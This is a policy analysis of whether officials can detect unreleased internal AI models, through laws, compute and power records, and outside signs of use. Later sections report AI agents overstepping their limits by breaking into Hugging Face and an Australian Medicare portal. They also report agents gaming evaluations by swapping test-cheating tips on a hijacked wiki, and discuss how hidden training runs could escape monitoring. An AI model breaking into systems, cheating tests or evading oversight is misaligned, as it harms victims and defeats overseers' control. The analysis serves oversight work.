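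*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares three newer proposals that were pending in December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, but that requirement alone would not alert officials to a model that is never released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see unreleased systems. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

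### Asking about a system nobody has reported

Kwon and Casper compared four texts as they stood in January 2026: the EU act with its code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. For each, they asked whether internal use triggers any duties, whether those duties keep up with a system that changes constantly, and whether regulators could find out about the system by themselves. They found weaknesses in all four on every count. Close reading of this kind can show where a company could lawfully stay silent, but not how often companies do.

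Even when a law clearly covers a model, the company's disclosures can become outdated because the model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day, training it on internal code and connecting it to more tools. By March it may be able to do far more, though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. California and New York let the company define which changes are large enough. The EU's code requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case no longer holds, which also leaves the judgement to the company. A quarterly summary would eventually reveal the changes, if the company described them.

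Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator cannot demand the facts it needs until it has shown that the law applies, which it needs those same facts to show. Whether a company or system falls under the law depends on how much computing the company used for training, what the system can do and how staff use it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, they argue, a company could run a very capable internal system for years in breach of its duty to cooperate, and officials might never discover it unless an employee told them or the company eventually released it.

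The argument is stronger for systems than for companies, because the leading developers are well known. An official could ask each of them for its most capable internal model. But the official usually lacks the power to insist on an answer, or a way to check it. Nuclear regulation shows that a legislature can supply both. Kwon and Casper note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at power plants have access to live monitoring data, so the commission does not have to guess what to request.

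General investigative powers can also partly make up for the limits of disclosure laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and subpoenaed the company around the start of October for details of its models' security and risks, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The attorney general did not have to wait for OpenAI to file a report under SB 53. But the investigation began because the models had attacked another company, and the state might have had no reason to investigate if they had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

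### What securities law and the law on false statements add

Going public gives Anthropic disclosure duties that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has had for two decades. A listed American company must publish annual and quarterly reports. It must also announce certain events, such as bankruptcy or a change of auditor, within four business days, but finishing a powerful AI model is not one of them.

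Companies also have no general duty to tell investors everything that might interest them. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements and half-truths about matters important to an investor. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks while it was holding them. The Court treated such denials as possible fraud, but said that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. By the same reasoning, a listed AI company can decline to discuss its internal models, but it would take a serious legal risk if it told investors that its best model was already on sale while staff were using a much stronger one.

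The rules are tighter when a company sells new shares. Its registration statement must include everything the law requires and anything else needed to keep that information from misleading buyers. Investors can sue over a material omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Even then, the company might reasonably describe its research in general terms and list the risks of unreleased models without saying what any particular one can do.

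Insider trading law may make a secret harder to keep than these reports do. Employees who know of an important unannounced capability cannot lawfully trade on that knowledge. If the company kept the secret for a year, it might have to stop everyone who knew from selling shares for most of that time. A long, unexplained trading ban could attract attention, though it would be easier to manage if only thirty people knew.

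Lying to the federal government can lead to prison, which for an individual is a much greater threat than a $1 million penalty that the company would pay. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies to a federal agency about a material matter within its authority faces up to five years in prison. The statement does not have to be under oath, and the agency does not need a legal right to an answer. An executive who falsely told CAISI that a model under test was the company's strongest could commit this crime, even though the test was voluntary.

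The same section makes it a crime to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". But in *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court held that this applies only if a law, regulation or government form required the person to disclose the fact. The 2023 order created such a requirement for large training runs, but its revocation removed the clearest basis for prosecuting silence. Federal law punishes a false answer severely, but officials have to ask first, and a company can usually refuse to reply. Only voluntary promises, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, make a refusal awkward.

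### What companies have filed and what California has enforced

Every publicly alleged breach of SB 53 so far concerns a released model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework, which SB 53 makes binding, required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

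By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations. In a new framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to rate each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control. OpenAI published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to tests it had published under a separate OpenAI framework.

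The Midas Project could make these accusations because OpenAI had published documents about each model, which anyone could compare with the company's promises. Companies publish no such documents for internal models, so the group could not make the same comparison if a company neglected its framework for a system that only its researchers used.

California sued OpenAI over unreleased models on 15 November, but only after the models had caused trouble outside the company. In February, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) had reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was setting up a programme to hold AI companies accountable. In its announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.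 The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and do not depend on its definition of an incident.

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how the state is implementing the law, supports letting companies design their own safeguards while officials check their claims. It also says that California needs better ways to evaluate models, must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and has not yet addressed AI that fully automates its own development.

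Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the California law took effect that it offered no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The internal-use summaries are the hardest part to check from outside. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page through which companies submit them, does not show how many the office has received. The office will begin publishing annual reports in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The statute requires those reports to cover incidents, in anonymous and combined form, but does not require them to mention the internal-use summaries.

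## What chips, electricity and buildings reveal

A company can lawfully stay silent about an internal model, but it cannot train one without chips, electricity and buildings, and other organisations keep records of all three. A chipmaker knows how many chips it sold, a utility knows how much power it delivered, and a county office has the building plans. An outsider can use these records to estimate fairly well how much computing power a developer has, but it is much harder to work out what the developer is doing with it.

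### Who keeps the records

OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reports that OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track. An official could therefore find out how much OpenAI or Anthropic was using by questioning a few suppliers, without approaching the developer. Google DeepMind probably runs mostly on its parent company's chips, so no outside supplier could provide the same information about it.

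| Record | Who holds it | Can the US government read it already? | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chipmakers | Totals are public, most buyers' names are not | Weeks after each quarter ends |
| Cloud contracts | The cloud company and the developer | Only what they announce or put in securities filings | At signing, or months later |
| Grid connection requests | Utilities and grid operators | Partly; regulators can ask for more | Usually before construction |
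| Electricity use | Utilities, or the site's own power plant | Usually only with a request or subpoena | Monthly or faster |
| Air permits for turbines and generators | State and local air agencies | Mostly | Before installation |
| Building, water and tax filings | Local governments | Mostly, though not always online | Before or during construction |
| Satellite and thermal images | Satellite and drone operators | Yes, by buying or taking them | Within days |

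Chip sales give the broadest picture. Epoch AI maintains a database of them built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the chips sold worldwide by January 2026 had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Companies need a licence to export advanced chips to some countries but not to sell them in the United States, so officials have no routine list of American buyers.

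A supplier's disclosures can reveal what its customer is buying. In May 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which also runs AI data centres, agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic. By 20 May, SpaceX's share prospectus had disclosed the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (Willison, 2026). In November the cloud company TensorWave announced a deal to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years (Dina, 2026). Neither supplier had a reason to keep its customer's name secret, since a large contract impresses investors.

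Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future computing and infrastructure, and a computing bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter. That quarter had ended almost four months before the prospectus became public, more than twice the seven weeks documented for Model 2.

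Anthropic's own property reveals very little about the computing capacity it has arranged to use. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The cloud companies know much more, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its computing needs. But Anthropic's software spreads its work over several clouds and four families of chips, so each supplier knows only about its own share.

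A large data centre normally needs a grid connection, and grid operators sometimes announce big new customers. Many developers are now also planning their own gas-fired plants, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of such planned capacity. Power from these plants may never pass through a utility's meter, but the turbines need an air-quality permit, as do the emergency diesel generators at almost every data centre. The permit usually gives the number and size of the machines. *Data Center Data Sources* lists some of the public registers that hold this information, including the federal Environmental Protection Agency's register of facilities and California's permits, generator registrations and environmental reviews.

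### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers measure a site they do not control. They find it through news reports, permits or satellite images of newly cleared land, and look for features that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Drone video and thermal images help them tell whether the site is running. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each one, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. Because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, they can use this figure to estimate how much power the chips can draw. They divide that estimate by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips.

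Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha at 210.5 megawatts, based on its seven cooling towers with two fans each. It calculated almost exactly the same capacity from the flow of cooling water listed in a permit. In other cases, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the figure from another source. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

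Larger mistakes happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Specialists also disagree. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, reports that Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a government could buy a second estimate.

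In late 2026 Epoch AI was following 96 sites whose computing equipment could together draw 15.1 gigawatts. It estimated that they held 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. A site's distance is less of an obstacle to tracking it than its small size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. If a small research group can measure Chinese data centres from abroad, the US government should be able to measure those on its own territory.

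It is harder to find out who uses a site. Epoch AI's researchers sometimes know a data centre's size but not its tenants, because contracts between developers and cloud companies are often secret. A government with subpoena power could ask the owner.

### Estimating what one developer has

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) combines several kinds of record to estimate how much computing power each developer used at the end of 2025.

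| Developer | Best estimate, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI worked out which chips Nvidia had been selling as that capacity grew, and how much power each type needed. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and the market price of an hour on a chip. This gave 1.64 million, very close to the first result. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

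OpenAI published its power capacity, but a secretive company would not. Anthropic's case is closer to that of a secretive company, because the main figure for its capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper. Satellite evidence supports the memo's figure. The New Carlisle campus alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic was probably its only major user.

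Chipmakers' reports can identify a user two steps down the supply chain. Nvidia told its investors that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful part of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself as an AI research and deployment company.

Outsiders without legal powers can estimate a leading developer's computing power to within a factor of about 1.5. Officials with access to cloud bills could estimate it much more accurately.

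### One more training run

The time a training run takes is the number of operations it needs, divided by the number of chips and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law starts to apply, on 100,000 chips that each perform 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4×10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

This assumes that an H100 does useful work at about 40% of its theoretical speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is a little optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on a similar chip with slower connections to other chips. At 25%, the run would take about 47 days.

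Epoch AI calculates that each H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs 1,453 watts, so 100,000 of them draw roughly 145 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. That is as much electricity as a small city uses, and a company with no other data centres would be conspicuous if it suddenly started drawing that much.

A 145-megawatt run would not stand out in OpenAI's fleet, since it would have used less than 8% of the company's capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, and reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. If OpenAI's capacity tripled again, it would reach 5.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and the run would use about 2.5% of it. OpenAI would be adding another 145 megawatts every two weeks on average.

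The run also uses far fewer chips than the margin of error in the estimates. The 90% interval for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 spans 940,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times the number of chips in the example. Working at the same rate, OpenAI's whole fleet could complete about 220 such runs in a year.

The company can take chips for the run from other work, so it doesn't need a new building, permit or purchase. Electricity use may hardly change either, because the chips would already have been busy. Data centres typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity. At New Carlisle, which has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, that range spans 207 megawatts, so an analyst who didn't know exactly how busy the site was could overlook the entire run.

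The run would be just as hard to detect in a company's spending. It uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $104 million to $208 million at the $1.50 to $3 per hour that Denain and Wu assume. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the run would account for about 1% to 2% of that quarter's total.

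A run ten times as large would be harder to overlook. A company would need a million H100s to finish it in 29 days, which is nearly all the computing power at Colossus 2. A cloud company would know that one customer had taken over a whole campus for a month, but permits and satellite images would show no change to the campus.

### How a developer divides its computing power

From chip and power records, an official can work out the most computing a company could have done. To judge whether the company has a hidden model, the official would also need to know how it divides its computing power among serving customers, training new models and using its own models internally. Companies rarely publish this breakdown.

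Epoch AI can estimate Google's total stock of AI chips fairly closely, but it thinks DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The best public clue is a statement from Alphabet's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025. This does not settle DeepMind's share, because the cloud business also sells DeepMind's models.

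A government that knew how much a company spends on research would still not know much about what the money was for. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies, measure money rather than computing operations, and are two years old for OpenAI. Still, a company that spends about nine-tenths of its research computing budget on work other than these final runs could easily fit another unreleased model into that spending.

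Financial accounts are more useful than electricity use because officials can subtract the cost of serving customers from total spending on computing. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, who paid it $4.5 billion. Serving customers thus cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue, but this ratio changes too fast for outsiders to rely on. At 60 cents per dollar, the $11.6 billion that Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026 would have required about $7 billion of computing, more than the company spent on computing for all purposes. Officials would need current internal accounts to do the subtraction properly, and the remainder would still combine ordinary experiments with the training and use of any hidden model.

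Internal deployment is the hardest use to isolate. When an AI agent writes code for one of the company's researchers, the chips do the same kind of work as when it writes code for a customer. A company could move 100,000 chips from customers to its own research agents without changing its power use, leases or buildings.

Officials can estimate research computing more easily for a developer that has never released a model than for a company with many customers. Nearly all of the developer's computing must go to research, so its total is a close estimate. Officials would have reason to visit a private company with no product and several hundred megawatts of AI chips. Safe Superintelligence could be easier to assess from chip and power records than OpenAI, provided that its suppliers identified it as the user.

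### Finding a data centre that nobody has declared

An established developer gains little from building a secret data centre while it can hide a model inside a known one. That would change if the government inspected the known sites. Researchers have studied secret data centres mostly in the context of international agreements, under which each country would want to know whether another was hiding AI chips.

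Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite surveillance works well for sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because they need cooling equipment that looks out of place on buildings of their size. The smaller a site is, the more it resembles an ordinary commercial building. The main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also think that a state or company that tried to conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed, though the upper end would be difficult.

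Electricity records have a similar problem. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency miners and many factories. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A steady load gives an inspector a reason to visit a building, but it doesn't prove that the building is used for AI.

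A large run also takes longer at a small site. With 10,000 H100s, the run in the example would last 289 days instead of 29, which gives employees and suppliers ten times as long to reveal it. A company could shorten the run by dividing it among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, many of which could host part of such a run. It concludes that governments should track chips rather than buildings.

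Chip records narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. That would be ample for a secret project, but a large American developer would have to acquire the chips without its usual suppliers recording the sale.

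*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends combining methods that fail for different reasons. Satellite or infrared images could identify a suspicious building, which inspectors could then visit. Records held by suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment could provide further evidence. If a developer spread its training over many small sites, images and inspections would be less useful, but whistleblower programmes and records that track each chip from the factory could still work.

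### Why hardware is becoming a weaker guide

The amount of hardware needed for a given capability falls every year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed, about threefold a year by the figure Stix and colleagues used. Together, these improvements cut the electricity needed for the same result by a factor of about 4.8 a year. The 145-megawatt run would need about 30 megawatts a year later and about 6 after two years, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect.

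The decline is smaller than it looks for a frontier capability, because the frontier moves too, and a model that matches the best system of two years ago is no longer worth hiding. Leading developers have so far used better chips and algorithms to do more rather than to shrink their data centres. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest site doubled every ten months, and its computing power every seven.

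Hidden improvements in algorithms are a more serious problem for officials because finding a better method doesn't change anything about the buildings. If an unreleased system raised the yearly gain from better algorithms to ninefold, as in Stix and colleagues' example, officials who assumed the usual threefold could count the company's chips correctly and still underestimate its effective computing power by a factor of three after a year.

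Public examples show that these differences can be large. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training computation. Running models has also become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. An estimate of how many research agents a company could run would be badly out of date within a year if it relied on chip counts alone.

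### What reports from chips and cloud companies would add

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under international agreements. Seven would create a register of where chips are, and five would require reports on how owners use them. Only two would make cloud companies verify who their customers are.

A register is the most practical of these, because few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-speed memory that AI chips need. An American register would give officials the list of domestic buyers they now lack and make a secret site much harder to equip, but it would do little to expose a secret model in a known data centre.

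Cloud companies could provide more direct evidence by reporting how many chips each customer used, where, and for how long. The 2023 executive order required owners of very large clusters to report them, but a list of clusters does not show which jobs ran on them. A monthly report on large jobs could have revealed the run in the example soon after it finished. The developer could not keep the run out of the report without the cloud company's help, although Google, which develops AI and runs its own cloud, would be reporting on itself.

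Officials would then have to learn what each job was for. Measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity can in principle help distinguish training from running a finished model, but the boundary is becoming less clear. Much recent training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and Denain and Wu point out that this consists largely of running the model. The measurements also would not show whether an agent was working for a customer or a researcher.

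Under the most intrusive proposals, developers would declare their workloads and inspectors would check them, for example by rerunning a sample and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues would also check whether declarations are plausible: a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would deserve further questions. A company that made a false declaration would also have to defend the lie. But inspectors who confirmed that 100,000 chips had been used for a month to train one model would know only that the model existed and roughly how large the run was. Someone would still have to test the model to find out what it could do.

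## Whether using a hidden system would give it away

Chip and power records cannot show what a hidden system can do, but its output might. A company gains nothing from a capability until somebody uses it, and most uses produce something other people can see, such as a product, a trade or a mathematical proof. The more the company uses the system, the more chances outsiders have to notice, though they would still have to rule out ordinary explanations for what they saw.

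| Use | What an outsider could see | How soon | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific discoveries | A paper, proof or patent | On publication; usually 18 months after filing for a patent | Talented researchers, or a released model |
| Software | Faster updates, many reports of security flaws | Weeks to months | Tools that anyone can buy |
| Trading | Unusual profits | Days for regulators, longer for others | A good trading firm |
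| Cyber operations | A break-in or stolen data | Days to months, if the victim notices | Criminals or a foreign state |
| Persuasion | Posts, adverts, a change in opinion | At once, but with no known author | A skilful campaign |
| AI research | A better model | At the next release, or never | More chips, new staff or a good idea |

The public learned of several unreleased models in 2026, some because their owners announced what the models had done and others because the models caused trouble elsewhere. These cases show how outsiders noticed hidden systems, but they can't be used to estimate how often outsiders missed one.

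### Scientific discoveries

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. Four days after the announcement, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

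Public statements made that connection clear. Alpöge himself credited Claude, and Anthropic had described in August an unreleased research version that produced a new result on the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis. Staff had asked that version to settle the hypothesis itself, and it could not. A reader who compared the two announcements could tell that Anthropic's internal systems, or its ways of using them, had improved a great deal in about three months.

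Outsiders seem to have had no idea before the announcement. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that include the Riemann Hypothesis, by the end of the year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that forecasters a week earlier still expected a proof in 2035. Williams shows a chart of one prediction market and remarks that the moment of the announcement is obvious without a label. If anyone who knew had been betting on the result, they had not moved the price much.

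Anthropic could have waited longer to publish the proof. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), Alpöge wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the Sunday before to ask about going public. He called the timing "horrible", since Anthropic had just sold its first shares to the public, but said he "could not live" if he waited longer. So he had the proof for at least five days, and probably longer. The case shows what an observer could see once the company chose to publish, but gives no reason to think the proof would have come out otherwise. It does suggest that a researcher with a famous result will badly want to tell people.

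A company that wanted credit for a discovery without the attention could attribute it to a person. That would have been somewhat plausible in this case, because another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been circulating a 900-page draft proof written without AI. But the supposed author would have to be able to answer questions about the argument. And no one would believe that a person had written 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language.

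Mathematicians also spread rumours about new results. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. In OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the company started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. OpenAI's agents had a solution four days later. Scientific American reports that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof circulated before the announcement. Rivals may therefore hear of a discovery before officials do, especially when it involves someone outside the company.

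The amount of computing would not have alerted anyone. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) across all the problems they attempted, which Willison values at $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had committed $50 billion to computing for the year, a rate at which it would spend $15 million in less than three hours.

Some discoveries are worth more if they are kept secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that the US government was considering as a standard. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack cut the effort needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government an advance copy, and published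 on 28 July. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack endangered no one, but until Anthropic told them, HAWK's designers would have seen no sign that their scheme was weaker than they thought.

The same would be true of a flaw in a cipher that people rely on, because intercepting and reading a message leaves no mark on it. The main difficulty is knowing that the flaw is real. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Anthropic also consulted academics, so more people knew about the attack.

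### Break-ins and escaped agents

A break-in is easier to notice than someone secretly reading a message, because the victim has a reason to investigate. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, three days after it ended. By then it had gone to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company could not identify the model behind the agent.

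OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies worked out what had happened. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

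Because Hugging Face had the server name, an investigator could probably have traced the attack to OpenAI without its help. Identifying the model would have been harder. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and one of them reproduced a central step of the attack. If OpenAI had blamed GPT-5.6 alone, the evidence on Hugging Face's servers might not have contradicted it.

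OpenAI had missed earlier warnings of its own. On 27 June staff investigated suspicious scanning by agents in a test and decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server that stored software packages. They closed that route, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A company cannot plan its secrecy very well when it does not know what its agents are doing.

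Independent researchers traced a second group of agents without help from OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they found more than 15,000 edits the agents had made over about two months to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned site about programming. The agents were swapping tips for cheating on OpenAI's tests. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to the company looked at the site.

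*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, made this public on 4 September, about three months after the site's moderators had started deleting the pages. OpenAI officials had known for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether there were other cases like it, and one of them said that it refused to answer. No American law required the company to answer, and the two members got their answer from volunteers and reporters instead.

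Without the account names, the researchers might not have been able to tell who was running the agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers later found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. They could read what the agents had written, but on most of the sites they could not link the activity to any company.

In Australia nobody noticed at all. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and messages that a minister later tabled in parliament:

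| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw is real |

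ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, based on the prime minister's first statement, but the tabled documents are the better source. According to the documents, OpenAI first notified Australia by email 83 days after the breach and 29 days after its own security team had recorded the incident. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Officials were unsure what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, and the government set up an inquiry that would also examine why its security agencies had missed the breach.

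Australia is not OpenAI's host government, and the agent had taken nothing very sensitive, so this was a weak test of what a determined state could find. Still, the victim was a national government, and it relied entirely on the company to tell it. In its email, OpenAI described a flaw in the portal and said that a model had found it, which revealed little about OpenAI itself. Information Age describes the agent as an internal one without the safeguards of public models, but that could be a modified version of a model already on sale.

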